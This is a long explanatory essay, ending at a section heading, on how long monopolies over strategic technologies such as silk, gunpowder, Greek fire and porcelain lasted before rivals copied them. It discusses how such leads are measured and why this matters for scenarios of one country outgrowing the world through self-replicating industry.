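# How Long Monopolies on Strategic Technologies Have Lasted Before Rivals Copied Them

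## What counts as a technological monopoly and how its length is measured

A technological monopoly is a period in which only one state, city or firm can make a technology that others want. China once held one in silk, and Venice held one in fine glass. Today the Dutch company ASML holds one in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print advanced computer chips. Some monopolies lasted for centuries, while others ended within a few years when a rival learned to make the same thing.

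The question also matters for arguments about industry in space. A replicator is a machine or industrial system that can build copies of itself from raw materials and energy. In practice it would probably be a complex of mines, smelters, workshops and solar panels. Because the copies can also build copies, capacity grows by doubling. If capacity doubles every year, an operator that starts three years before its rival will be eight times the rival's size for as long as both grow at that rate.

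Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. It argues that a country with a temporary lead might make that lead permanent by taking the energy and materials of the solar system. The country would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. The essay treats copying by countries that are behind as the most serious objection to this scenario. Whether one country could outgrow the rest therefore depends largely on how long leads last, and any estimate of that depends first on what one chooses to measure.

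### Lead, first copy, parity and counter

A lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a named rival reaching the same one. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a US Air Force thesis on radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, Brow (2017) points out that an edge over a terrorist group or a poor government is easier to get and lasts longer than one over a near-equal. A lead in years differs from a gap in output. If two industries double their output at the same rate, the years between them stay fixed while the gap in output keeps widening.

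The first copy is the first working example a rival makes, whatever its quality or cost. Parity comes later, when the rival makes the technology at comparable quality and scale. Strictly speaking, the first copy ends the monopoly, but the leader may keep a long lead in quality or volume.

Economic historians have made a similar distinction. Wilkins (1974), in *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology*, credits the economist Michael Posner with the term "international imitation lag" and adds two "absorption gaps", which she illustrates with Indian cotton. Both gaps start when British machine-made cloth first arrives in India. One ends when a mill with Indian owners, Indian managers and mainly Indian technicians makes such cloth efficiently, and the other when modern Indian mills make, say, half of the country's cotton textiles.

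Wilkins also questioned who counts as the copier. In the 1890s, for example, the Royal Dutch oil company relied on American drillers in the Dutch East Indies. Her tentative test was whether the business would fail or be seriously disrupted if the foreigners went home. This test is stricter than counting the first copy, because a rival can hire a few foreign craftsmen to make one and still be unable to carry on without them.

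A counter is a cheaper or different technology that removes the leader's advantage without copying it. *Power and Arms* (Larsen 2018), a thesis on the spread of military innovations, gives two examples that differ greatly in cost. Serbian forces used camouflage against the American-led air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. Early modern engineers responded to better cannon with the low, broad-angled bastion fortress, which was itself an innovation. A counter does not end a monopoly in the strict sense, because the leader may remain the only maker of a technology that now gives it little advantage.

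### When the clock starts

Copying is one part of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator by trade, migration, publication, theft or rediscovery. An analyst can measure the time taken to copy a technology from its invention, its first use, the date a rival learns of it, or the date the rival decides to copy it. These dates can be decades apart.

Larsen follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in separating an incubation period from a demonstration point. Incubation lasts from a device's first appearance until its users know how to get much out of it. Color televisions and compact disc players went through an incubation period before sales took off. The tank did too: the British used it at Cambrai in 1917, but the Germans had worked it into a full method of war only by the Second World War. The demonstration point comes when a first mover's action lets other states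 see roughly what the innovation can do. Horowitz dates the pressure to adopt from that point. Counting from the invention would include years in which even the inventor may not have had much worth copying.

Brow also holds that diffusion normally begins once a state uses a technology, because other states then know at least that it is feasible. But states also spy on each other, so a rival may learn of a weapon before anyone uses it, and may then do nothing for years.

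Which of these dates to use depends on the question. The invention date is better for measuring how long the leader had the technology to itself. If the question is how hard copying is, the date of the rival's decision is better because it leaves out the years when nobody was trying. The decision date is probably also the more useful guide to a future race in which every large state is already watching the others.

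### When the clock stops

The measured length of a nuclear monopoly can depend heavily on how its end date is defined. Analysts traditionally counted a state as nuclear from its first test. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans 2010) describes how they drifted toward an earlier marker, the possession of enough fissile material for one bomb, without ever quite deciding to. In November 1993 an American intelligence estimate put the odds that North Korea already had one or two weapons at better than even. The country first tested a weapon in 2006, and the yield was probably less than one kiloton, so poor that Hymans thought North Korea still did not qualify as a nuclear weapon state.

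India's case is just as hard to date. Its 1974 test yielded perhaps two to four kilotons, and its own scientists wanted another test before they would put weapons into service. India tested again in 1998 but, according to the assessment Hymans accepts, still needed at least another year before it could claim a usable force. A historian could defend 1974, 1998 or 1999 as the year India caught up.

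Hymans prefers to keep the nuclear test as the main marker because it is public and hard to dispute, though he concedes that the United States never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima. It can still be unclear whether a state has a weapon. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* quotes the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who called Iran a "threshold state", one with the capability but perhaps no weapon. The definition of a first copy requires a working example, so a threshold state has not yet made a first copy.

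Large data sets can also mislead, because they may record when a state first used a weapon rather than when it first made one. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records which states used each of 29 weapon types in every year from 1816 to 2023, and the journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31. Hariri and Wingender count a state as an adopter once its army or police uses the weapon, whether the state built it or bought it abroad. The adoption date can therefore fall long before the first copy, and some adopters never make a copy.

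An invented example shows the possible start and end dates for a monopoly. In 1800 a glassworks in the city of Arden makes the first lens of a new type. Arden's navy starts using the lenses in 1806. An envoy from the rival city of Brill reports on them in 1811, and Brill's council votes money to copy them in 1814. In 1818 a Brill workshop makes one cloudy but usable lens. In 1825 Brill's opticians find that a cheap mirror can do most of what the lens does, and by 1830 Brill also makes lenses as good as Arden's, and as many of them.

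| Clock starts with | First copy (1818) | Counter (1825) | Parity (1830) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (1800) | 18 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| First use (1806) | 12 years | 19 years | 24 years |
| Rival learns of it (1811) | 7 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| Rival decides to copy (1814) | 4 years | 11 years | 16 years |

Someone who believes that secrets leak quickly can cite the 4 years from decision to first copy, while someone who believes they last can cite the 30 years from invention to parity. A more cautious writer can cite the 12 years from first use to first copy. All three figures are based on correct dates, but the strict monopoly lasted 18 years. The 30-year figure is the least fair because it compares Arden's first lens with Brill's mature industry. If Arden reached volume production only in 1809, its lead in volume production was 21 years.

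The differences in measured length are a minor problem for ordinary history, but they outweigh everything else for an industry that doubles in size every year. At that rate, the leader grows 16-fold in 4 years, about 4,000-fold in 12, and about a billion-fold in 30.

### Monopolies that have not ended

ASML's monopoly has not ended, so only its minimum length is known. Statisticians call this a censored case. Leaving such cases out makes monopolies look shorter than they are, because the ones still running include some of the most durable.

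Suppose three of five monopolies ended after 3, 6 and 9 years, and the other two are still in force after 10 and 20. The median of the three finished cases is 6 years, but the median of all five is 9, however long the remaining two last. We can't calculate the average of all five until both have ended, and treating today's date as their end would underestimate it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles such data by counting each case for as long as it has been observed.

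Some monopolies end without a copy, either because the makers die without passing on the recipe or because a countermeasure appears and rivals lose interest. These cases give only a lower bound on the time to a first copy, so treating the date the last workshop closed as the date a rival succeeded would be wrong.

### Which monopolies people remember

A list of monopolies drawn up from memory will include too few that were brief or brought no advantage over rivals, partly because secrets that last are more likely to become famous. A workshop that kept a process to itself for eighteen months before its neighbor worked it out left no legend and often no documents. Larsen gives the example of the French navy, which between 1850 and 1880 was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel hull. Few scholars remember it as a great innovator,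 because it never turned these firsts into an advantage over Britain.

Careful studies can have the same fault. Brow chose stealth as a case mainly because the advantage had lasted so long. This is a sensible way to study the features that long advantages share, but it can't show how often they occur. Hariri and Wingender included an improved version of an existing weapon only if its superiority led to widespread use, which excludes those that hardly spread. This probably biases their data the other way, toward fast copying.

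The remedy is to settle the list before looking at the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe did this for weapons. Before turning to the cases, they defined their set as every technology that states have used to arm themselves with distinct weapons or platforms since about the industrial revolution. Nobody has a comparable list for luxury goods or industrial processes before 1800, and perhaps nobody could make one.

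A different error comes from technologies that nobody tried to copy. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, so a naive count gives it a lead of more than half a century, but for most of that time no other state was seriously trying. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg (2024), lists the ways rivals can respond under Horowitz's theory: a state may adopt the innovation, counter it, seek allies or turn neutral. Only adoption can produce a copy. Larsen cites the British Army after Napoleon, which could have adopted mass conscription but did not, because its leaders thought it would do too much political harm at home and had alliances to fall back on. Half a century without a copy may mean that copying was hard or that nobody thought it worth the money, and we cannot tell which from the length alone.

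### The four layers of a secret

A rival trying to copy a technology such as porcelain or the atomic bomb may lack one or more of four things: the knowledge that it is possible, an understanding of how it works, the ability to make it, and the materials or suppliers it requires.

The hardest thing to hide about a technology is that it is possible, because any public use reveals this. This knowledge can help rivals a lot, since once they know an approach works, they can stop searching for others. Forethought cites OpenAI's announcement of o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published a graph of performance against the computing power spent on each answer, and Forethought judges that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

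Rivals can often learn how a product works by examining it. According to the essay, governments probably couldn't stop a rival from getting hold of a chip, a phone or a robot and taking it apart. Wilkins describes an older case that is less clear-cut. A businessman named Moulton took samples of Charles Goodyear's treated rubber from America to England, hoping to sell the inventor's secret. The English inventor Thomas Hancock then developed his own process. His lawyers denied that he had learned it from the samples, but the samples at least showed him that such a treatment was possible.

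Much of the knowledge needed to make a technology is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and documents and drawings don't capture it. A rival that has the drawings and a sample can therefore still spend years failing to make a usable copy. Workers take this knowledge with them when they change employers. Wilkins notes that in the 1850s, American investors in a Scottish rubber plant brought in skilled labor from the United States, partly because they feared that British rubber workers would stay just long enough to learn the firm's secrets and then leave with them.

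Materials and suppliers need not be secret. A rival may know which ore, machine tool or chemical it needs and have no way to buy it. Export controls and embargoes work mostly by blocking such purchases. Wilkins cites research by Joseph Bower of Harvard, which found that spending rises steeply as a product moves from research to production, and that factories, tools and trained labor are the expensive part.

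The layers of a single monopoly can therefore end at very different dates. When a chronicler writes that a foreign court "obtained the secret", the court may have obtained only some of them.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

A dated archaeological find gives the latest possible date for an invention, and later excavations may push that date back. An object found abroad may be an import unless kilns, molds or manufacturing waste lie near it. Excavations also cannot show when a foreign ruler heard of a technique or agreed to pay for it.

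Historians can find those dates in archived payments, spies' reports and court records. But officials wrote these documents for their own purposes, and a ban shows only that a government was worried. Britain restricted machinery exports, but Wilkins notes that a substantial number of British machines still reached the United States, where Americans copied and modified them.

Comparing cases can suggest why one monopoly outlasted another. Brow compares three technologies on four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security, and how well a state fitted the technology into its forces. With more variables than cases, a comparison cannot establish which variable explains the difference. Statistics on many cases can give a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases or how long it lasted, but the result depends on which cases were included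 and what counted as adoption.

Forecasts show what informed people expected. They are evidence of how long a lead lasted only once someone has checked them against events. The 1993 American estimate, for example, is better evidence about opinion in Washington than about North Korean bombs.

Forethought's essay first models countries that neither trade nor copy one another, and finds that the largest pulls further ahead of the others. It then adds trade and copying. The essay's greatest uncertainty is how strong and how fast copying would be, which a growth model has to take as an assumption.

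## Silk, gunpowder and Greek fire in archaeology and chronicles

Popular histories describe China's silk monopoly as one of the longest on record. *Fibroin nanoparticles*, a review of silk's use in drug delivery, repeats the familiar account that only China made silk for thousands of years because its empires guarded the technique. Gunpowder and Greek fire, the burning liquid that Byzantine warships sprayed at their enemies, have similar reputations. For silk and gunpowder, though, much of the delay came from distance. Before about 1300, news, samples and craftsmen could take generations to cross Asia, so a technology could stay in one place without anyone hiding it. A long premodern lead is therefore a useful precedent for a modern race only if we subtract the years that slow contact added.

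### Which silk China monopolized

Sericulture is the rearing of silkworms for their cocoons. The domestic silkworm, *Bombyx mori*, descends from a wild moth, and nobody knows when the Chinese began to rear it. *Biomolecular Evidence of Silk from 8,500 Years Ago* reports traces of silk protein in the soil of tombs at Jiahu, an early farming site in central China. The traces show that people there had silk, but they may have gathered it from wild cocoons. *Fibroin nanoparticles* lists firmer finds: a cocoon from Shanxi, carbon-dated to between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a silk cloth from Henan, used to wrap a child's body in about 3630 BC. *Silkworm cultivation predating the Silk Road in southern Central Asia (2000 BCE)* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the early use of the domestic silkworm between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. The later figure, about 3000 BC, is the safer starting date for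 calculating how long China's monopoly lasted.

The Indus civilization had silk in the third millennium BC, so even then China was not the only place with it. Good, Kenoyer and Meadow (2009), in *New Evidence for Early Silk in the Indus Civilization*, examined threads preserved inside beads and ornaments from Harappa and Chanhu-daro, two cities in what is now Pakistan. Under an electron microscope, the fibers from Harappa looked like the silk of two wild moths native to South Asia, not that of *Bombyx mori*. The published article dates the finds to 2450–2000 BC.

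The thread from Chanhu-daro also appeared to have been reeled, or unwound from the cocoon as one long filament. Reeling requires killing the insect first, because an emerging moth breaks the filament into short pieces that can only be spun. Historians had regarded reeling as a Chinese secret. The species at Chanhu-daro is doubtful, since the manuscript of the article names one moth in its results and suggests another in its conclusions. Zhou and colleagues also note that critics have challenged the methods behind most claims of very early silk outside China. But later texts confirm that other silks existed. Aristotle described a silk industry that had begun on the Greek island of Kos, and the Roman writer Pliny sneered at men who wore such cloth.

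China's monopoly therefore covered only silk from the domesticated mulberry silkworm. Wild silk was a substitute, but it did not counter the monopoly because foreign buyers still wanted the Chinese product. Wu's *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology* cites a third-century Chinese account of the Roman Empire, according to which its people wove wild silk but were still anxious to get silk from China.

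Even this narrower monopoly may have ended much earlier than historians thought. Zhou and colleagues found three cocoons at Sapalli Tepe, a Bronze Age fortress in southern Uzbekistan, and dated one directly to 1940–1765 BC. Proteins in one cocoon matched both the domestic silkworm, *Bombyx mori*, and its wild ancestor. A second cocoon contained protein fragments specific to the domestic species, and the third had lost its main silk proteins. They also found mulberry charcoal at Sapalli Tepe and two nearby sites. Mulberry's share of the wood charcoal rose from 10 percent at the earliest site to more than 60 percent at the latest.

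If the identification is right, the first copy came roughly 1,100 years after 3000 BC, or 4,600 years after the silk at Jiahu. But the identification rests on three cocoons from one room, which are as small as those of the wild ancestor. Nobody knows whether people in the region went on rearing silkworms. If the practice died out, China would have regained its monopoly, and the later copies would still be informative.

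### From Korea and Japan to Khotan

The dates for the eastward spread of silk production come mainly from Chinese histories. The *Book of Han*, from the first century AD, credits a refugee nobleman named Jizi with teaching the people of Korea to farm and raise silkworms about a thousand years earlier. The story is a legend, but it suggests that Koreans had silkworms by the time it was written down. The third-century *Records of the Three Kingdoms* describes people in Japan growing mulberry trees and raising silkworms. Each text gives only the latest possible date for the transfer.

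To the west, the first well-documented copier was Khotan, an oasis kingdom in the Tarim Basin, in what is now western China. In the seventh century, the Buddhist pilgrim Xuanzang recorded a story that a princess from an "eastern kingdom" married the king of Khotan and smuggled in silkworm eggs. In the story, she then had a decree carved in stone forbidding anyone to kill the worms.

Wu places the real transfer between the second century BC, when regular trade across the region began, and the third century AD. Archaeologists have found pierced cocoons near Khotan, the oldest from before the fourth century. Painted panels from the eighth century show the princess, but they prove only that local people knew the tale. Zhou and colleagues report that other writers date the marriage to the first century AD or to 440. The date of 440 is hard to reconcile with the older cocoons.

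Living near silk producers was not enough to make a people copy them. The Sogdians, merchants based around Samarkand, lived much nearer to Khotan than the Byzantines did, and Feltham (2009), in *Justinian and the International Silk Trade*, stresses their large part in the silk trade. Yet Wu finds no compelling evidence that they reared silkworms before the eighth century. Sogdian envoys who came to Constantinople in about 570 to sell silk were surprised when the emperor showed them his own silkworms. One possible reason the Sogdians did not take up silk production earlier is that they made a good living by carrying silk and had little to gain from making it common.

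### Justinian's silkworms

Procopius, in *The Roman Silk Industry*, tells how silkworm eggs reached Constantinople, the capital of the eastern Roman or Byzantine Empire. Around 552, monks arrived from "India" and learned that the emperor Justinian wanted to stop buying silk from his Persian enemies. They told him they had learned how to make silk while living in a country called Serinda. The worms would not survive the journey, they said, but the eggs would, and people could hatch them later by keeping them warm under dung. Justinian promised a large reward. The monks went back, returned with eggs, hatched them and fed the worms on mulberry leaves.

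A second Byzantine writer of the same century, Theophanes of Byzantium, wrote that a single Persian carried the eggs in the hollow stem of a plant. Both versions mention the eggs and the mulberry leaves and place the event in the same reign, but they differ on who did it. Neither gives the length of the journey, though Imperium Romanum's *Justinian I the Great and silk*, a popular account, puts it at about two years.

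Historians have proposed locations for Serinda ranging from Syria to Indochina. Wu narrowed the choice by comparing silk-production techniques. Chinese farmers heated their rearing houses with fire and killed the insects inside the cocoons, usually in boiling water. In Theophanes's account the worms "grew wings", so the importer let the moths emerge, as people did around Khotan. This makes Khotan or one of its neighbors the most likely source. Theophanes's account is weak evidence by itself, because anyone with a small stock of imported eggs would have to let the first moths emerge in order to breed more. But Byzantine writers from the twelfth to fourteenth centuries describe the same practice, when breeding stock was no longer scarce.

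If Wu is right, Justinian's agents got the secret of silk-making from an earlier copier rather than from China, some 250 to 750 years after that copier had learned it. Once one rival has copied a technology, the original leader can no longer control who copies it next.

### Why eggs and leaves were enough

Silkworm eggs spared a rival most of the work of discovering how to make silk, because the worms produce the fiber and breed more worms. European porcelain makers, by contrast, had to work out a recipe and a firing process for themselves. The importer of silkworms needed to know how to store and hatch the eggs, what to feed the worms and how to handle the cocoons, all of which the monks could explain in a conversation.

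Storing the silkworm eggs was the hardest part. The eggs lie dormant between laying and hatching, and the importer in Theophanes's account hatched his at the beginning of spring. Wu infers that a moth in the Tarim Basin had laid them the previous spring or autumn. Modern breeders can extend dormancy to two years by controlling the temperature, and carrying the eggs in a hollow stem may have helped keep conditions steady.

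A small sample was enough because silkworms multiply fast. A female moth lays several hundred eggs. If just fifty of her daughters survived to breed, and each of them did as well, the fourth generation would contain more than six million breeding females. The leaves would run out long before that. Mulberry trees take years to grow, so the number of trees limited how fast production could expand.

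For centuries after the eggs arrived, Byzantine growers spun short fibers from pierced cocoons instead of reeling silk, the best Chinese technique. Spinning takes more labor than reeling and produces a rougher, less even thread. An older history by Vasilief, in *Commerce during the reign of Justinian*, states that the new industry made rapid progress, with large mulberry plantations. Wu finds instead that the empire relied heavily on imported raw silk until at least the tenth century, and that there is no solid evidence of Byzantine sericulture before the eleventh. In one collection of patterned silks from the Mediterranean and the Near East, made between about 600 and 1300, spun silk forms only a very small share of the yarn.

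Byzantium therefore had a first copy within perhaps a few years of Justinian's decision, but some 400 to 500 more years passed before its own raw silk mattered much. The length of this delay is uncertain, because few texts on silk production survive from those centuries, and small rural producers could easily have left no trace. Wu suggests that the poor quality of the thread plausibly explains the slow growth.

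### The death penalty story

Many popular accounts, including Imperium Romanum's account of the monks, add that China executed anyone who revealed how to make silk or took silkworms abroad. Vasilief writes that the smugglers evaded "Chinese inspectors". Neither Procopius nor Theophanes mentions inspectors, a Chinese law or any danger of execution, and if the eggs came from Khotan, no Chinese official could have stopped the smugglers.

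Xuanzang's story of the princess is better evidence of a ban, since smuggling implies one. But Xuanzang wrote it down at least three centuries after the event, and the "eastern kingdom" may have been Loulan, another state in the Tarim Basin, rather than China. The only penalty recorded in Wu's sources is from Khotan itself, where people who killed silkworms lost the right to farm silk for several years.

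Other evidence makes a strict Chinese policy of secrecy look unlikely. In about 540, a decade or so before the monks met Justinian, the Chinese writer Jia Sixie completed a farming encyclopedia that describes mulberry growing and silkworm rearing in detail, including two ways of killing the insects. A wall painting in Samarkand shows Chinese envoys of the mid-seventh century presenting strings of cocoons to the Sogdian king. The Chinese account of the Roman Empire that Wu cites states, wrongly, that the Romans bred mulberry silkworms, and a government that believed this could hardly have thought it was guarding a monopoly.

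A great many Chinese households knew how to raise silkworms. If a death penalty had kept all of them from sharing that knowledge for three thousand years, there would probably be more evidence of it than a story about a princess. A local or temporary ban on exporting silkworm eggs is still quite possible.

### Gunpowder

Gunpowder gives a cleaner test of how distance affected copying, because some rivals lived next to the inventor and others at the far end of Eurasia. It is a mixture of saltpetre, sulfur and charcoal. A Chinese alchemical text, which historians often place in the ninth century, warns that people who heated saltpetre and sulfur with honey had burned their hands and faces, and even the house. The first military recipes appear in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a manual that Song dynasty officials completed in 1044 and that survives only in later editions. Its mixtures were mostly suited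 to producing fire and smoke, and had too little saltpetre for a powerful explosion.

In the later eleventh century the Song government forbade private sales of saltpetre and sulfur to foreigners, to keep the ingredients of gunpowder from its enemies. The ban could work only while the Song held the land and the workshops. In 1127 the Jin, a dynasty founded by the Jurchen people of Manchuria, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, and went on to take most of northern China and many of its craftsmen. By 1221 Jin troops were hurling iron-cased bombs into a Song city. A decade later they used bombs and fire lances, tubes that shot out flame, against the Mongols. The Mongols destroyed the Jin in 1234 and used gunpowder bombs in their invasion of Japan in 1274.

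Counting from 1044, the Song lead over the Jin lasted between 83 years, if the Jin began making the weapons as soon as they held Kaifeng, and 177 years, if we count to the iron bombs of 1221. Both figures overstate how hard the weapons were to copy, because the Jin state did not exist until 1115 and did not go to war with the Song until 1125. Counting from the start of that war, the Jin needed between 2 and 96 years, and the low end is more plausible because their army had just captured an arsenal.

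Gunpowder appeared much later in Europe and the Near East. *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, by Kokoszko and Leszka, reports no evidence of saltpetre in either region before the thirteenth century. In about 1240 the botanist Ibn al-Baytar described it under an Arabic name that means "snow of China". The Syrian writer Hasan al-Rammah recorded gunpowder recipes in about 1280. In England, Roger Bacon described a small exploding toy in 1267, and Latin recipes were circulating by about 1300. China's lead over Europe was therefore about 220 to 260 years counting from the manual of 1044, and up to two centuries longer counting from the alchemists' warning.

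The lead in guns was much shorter. The oldest Chinese gun with a date on it is from 1298, and archaeologists link another to battles of 1287 and 1288. Florence ordered metal cannon and iron balls in 1326, and an English manuscript of about the same year has a picture of a gun. By these dates, Europe was only 30 to 40 years behind. Some archaeologists date a bronze gun from northwestern China to the 1220s, which would widen the gap to a century. Even so, the gun crossed Eurasia faster than gunpowder had. By then the Mongols ruled from China to the Black Sea, and people, goods and weapons moved more easily across the continent. This may explain the faster spread, and the dates fit, but no surviving document traces the gun's route.

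European gunmakers copied China's invention and eventually overtook it. They made longer and stronger barrels, and European powder makers learned to form the mixture into grains, which burned more evenly. By the 1520s, Chinese officials were copying the breech-loading guns that Portuguese ships had brought, and in the next century they copied heavier European cannon. Historians disagree about why Europe pulled ahead. One explanation is that European states fought each other almost constantly and had thin stone walls that cannon could knock down, while Chinese cities had massive walls of packed earth that early cannon could barely damage. China was still among the leaders some three centuries after the military manual of 1044, but its head start did not become a permanent advantage, because each improvement was a new invention that a rival could make first.

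### Greek fire

Byzantium's rivals lived on its borders, saw Greek fire in use and had every reason to want it, so distance cannot explain why the monopoly lasted so long. The chronicler Theophanes the Confessor, writing more than a century later, credited the weapon to Kallinikos, an architect who had fled from Syria. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, date its first success to about 673, when it destroyed Arab ships near Constantinople. They add that Theophanes also mentions ships with the necessary tubes in 671–672, so Kallinikos may only have improved an existing device.

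Most historians now think that the main ingredient of Greek fire was petroleum, probably thickened with resin. The crew heated the oil in a sealed container over a brazier, raised the pressure with a pump called a siphon, and opened a valve. The oil shot out of a swiveling bronze nozzle past a flame. Kokoszko and Leszka give the range as about 15 meters and the temperature as more than 1,000°C. *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (Haldon, 2006) discusses a rival theory by Theodoros Korres, who argued that the Byzantines used catapults to throw containers of the fuel.

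The tenth-century emperor Constantine VII set out the official policy in a manual of statecraft. Greek fire was to be made only among Christians in Constantinople, and no other nation was to receive it or learn how to make it. He wrote that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, which would put the invention more than three centuries before Kallinikos. The tale was presumably meant to frighten officials into silence.

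The historian Alex Roland proposed in 1992 that Byzantium divided the knowledge of Greek fire among different people. A working weapon required the right oil, a way of preparing it, a heater, a pump, a nozzle and a trained crew, and in Roland's account hardly anyone knew about all of these. Enemies therefore could not get the recipe from a captured sailor, and a captured siphon was of little use to them without the fuel and the training.

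In 812 the Bulgarian ruler Krum took the Black Sea port of Mesembria and captured 36 siphons and a quantity of Greek fire. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov concluded that the Bulgarians had thereby learned its secret. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree. They argue that the siphons were built for ships, which the Bulgarians had no navy to supply, and that nobody could operate them safely without knowing the right temperature and pressure. The town probably held ready-made fuel but had nobody who could make more, and inspecting the liquid might reveal its main ingredients but not their proportions.

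They also point out that the Bulgarians did not use anything that could have been Greek fire until a siege between 986 and 1016, at least 174 years later, and even that case is doubtful. This argument is weaker than the others, because a people without warships might not have used the weapon even if they had understood it.

Rivals may have copied Greek fire, although it is often said that nobody did. Constantine VII admitted that a military governor had once betrayed the secret, though he added that fire from heaven then consumed the man. Some modern scholars think the Arabs learned it in the 830s from Euphemios, a Byzantine commander in Sicily. A ninth-century Latin manuscript, now in Wolfenbüttel, Germany, describes "Saracens" who build a furnace at the front of a ship, heat a copper vessel of naphtha and other materials, and squirt the contents at the enemy through a bronze tube. Kokoszko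 and Leszka use this passage as evidence of Byzantine practice, but if the writer did mean Saracens, it describes a first copy by the Arabs.

On that reading the monopoly lasted about 160 years, from the 670s to the 830s. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides put the weapon's last use no earlier than the 1180s, so if the Arabs never had it, the monopoly lasted some 500 years and ended without a rival copying the weapon. Kokoszko and Leszka hold that even if the Arabs had learned to make it, they would have been far worse than the Byzantines at using it. That is possible, but they offer little direct evidence.

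Rivals could also manage without an exact copy of Greek fire. Armies had used burning pitch and sulfur since at least the fifth century BC, and both Arabs and Byzantines fought with quicklime. Enemy crews learned to keep out of range and to cover the vulnerable parts of their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. When Byzantine ships attacked the Bulgarian fortress of Vidin with fire in 1002–1003, the defenders put it out. Greek fire also needed a favorable wind and a fairly calm sea. A rival with its own naphtha and these defenses might reasonably have decided that copying the full system was not worth the effort.

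The Byzantines eventually lost Greek fire themselves. References to it become rare around the time of the Fourth Crusade, which sacked Constantinople in 1204. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides offer two explanations: people forgot how to build the device, or the empire lost access to the oil. A tenth-century list cited by Haldon gives some support to the second, because it places the oil sources north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus, where Byzantine access later shrank. The first is also plausible if Roland is right that the Byzantines protected the secret by dividing the knowledge among specialists, because the deaths of a few of them could have left nobody able to build the device.

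### Subtracting the distance

Contact between China and the Mediterranean was slow, and the news that got through was often wrong. Traders told China's neighbors that silk was the wool of sheep sprinkled with water and left in the sun. In AD 97 the Chinese envoy Gan Ying set out for the Roman Empire but failed to reach it, and had to rely on what Parthian sailors told him. Scholars think his report led the Chinese to believe, wrongly, that the Romans had silkworms.

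The table below splits each lead at the point of contact, when a rival could regularly get the product or meet its makers. For silk, it starts the lead at 3000 BC and leaves out Sapalli Tepe.

| Technology and copier | Years before contact | Years from contact to first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mulberry silk, Khotan | About 2,800 | 0 to 500 |
| Mulberry silk, Byzantium | About 3,000 | About 500 |
| Gunpowder, the Jin | About 80 | 2 to 96 |
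| Gunpowder, Europe | About 200 | 26 to 59 |
| Greek fire, the Arabs | None | About 160, or no copy in 500 |

For Byzantine silk, we date contact from the first century AD, when Chinese silk was reaching Roman markets. For European gunpowder, we date it from 1241, when Mongol armies entered Hungary. Either date could be wrong by decades.

Most of silk's three thousand years fall in the first column, when there was little or no need for secrecy. The second column is an upper limit on how long secrecy worked, because it includes years when nobody was trying to copy the technology. Romans bought silk for about five centuries before Justinian decided to produce it, and he obtained silkworms within a few years. Greek fire is the only case in the table with immediate contact, strong demand and a documented policy of secrecy, so its 160 years or more are the best premodern evidence that a state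 could keep a secret from determined neighbors.

The cocoons from Sapalli Tepe make the silk figures less certain. Millet from East Asia had reached Central Asia by about the same time as the cocoons, while wheat, barley and sheep had moved the other way. If silkworms came west with the millet, some contact existed two thousand years before the Silk Road, and the period in the first column for silk should be far shorter. Silk-making would then have reached Sapalli Tepe through ordinary exchange between farming peoples, with no sign that anyone tried to prevent it.

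## Porcelain and Venetian glass in workshop and state archives

Porcelain and fine glass were harder to copy than silk. To copy a porcelain bowl, potters had to find the right minerals, build a hotter kiln and learn to fire it. Factory records and state archives let historians date many attempts at copying to the year, and a few to the day. In most cases, rivals gained the skill by hiring or capturing people who already had it. The main exception is Saxony, where experimenters worked out how to make porcelain themselves.

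### What makes porcelain hard

Porcelain is a white, glassy ceramic that does not absorb water and lets light through where it is thin. Chinese potters made it from kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at very high temperatures, and petuntse, a crushed rock containing feldspar and similar minerals, which melt more easily. Near 1,300°C the rock melts and fills the gaps between the clay particles, while the kaolin stops the pot from slumping. The melt sets into glass as the pot cools, and the finished porcelain is too hard for a steel knife to scratch. The pot collapses in the kiln if the mixture has too little kaolin and stays porous if it has too little petuntse.

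Ordinary earthenware needs only about 1,000°C, so most potters outside East Asia had neither a kiln hot enough for porcelain nor any reason to look for its minerals. They could not learn much from a finished bowl. Porcelain looked smooth and glassy, and many European buyers guessed that it was a kind of glass.

When China's monopoly began depends on how porcelain is defined. Chinese archaeologists usually count the hard, green-glazed ware of about the second century AD as porcelain. Western writers tend to reserve the word for ware with a white, translucent body, which kilns in northern China were making by about 600. Korean potters, who had long been in contact with Chinese kilns, made both kinds by about the tenth century. By the Western definition, then, China's monopoly lasted three or four hundred years.

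Japan took much longer, although it was close to both countries and had imported their wares for centuries. By tradition, Japan first made porcelain around 1616, at Arita on the island of Kyushu. Japanese armies had brought back potters from their invasions of Korea in the 1590s, about twenty years earlier, and tradition credits one of these potters, Yi Sam-pyeong, with finding the right stone near Arita.

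### From Florence to Meissen

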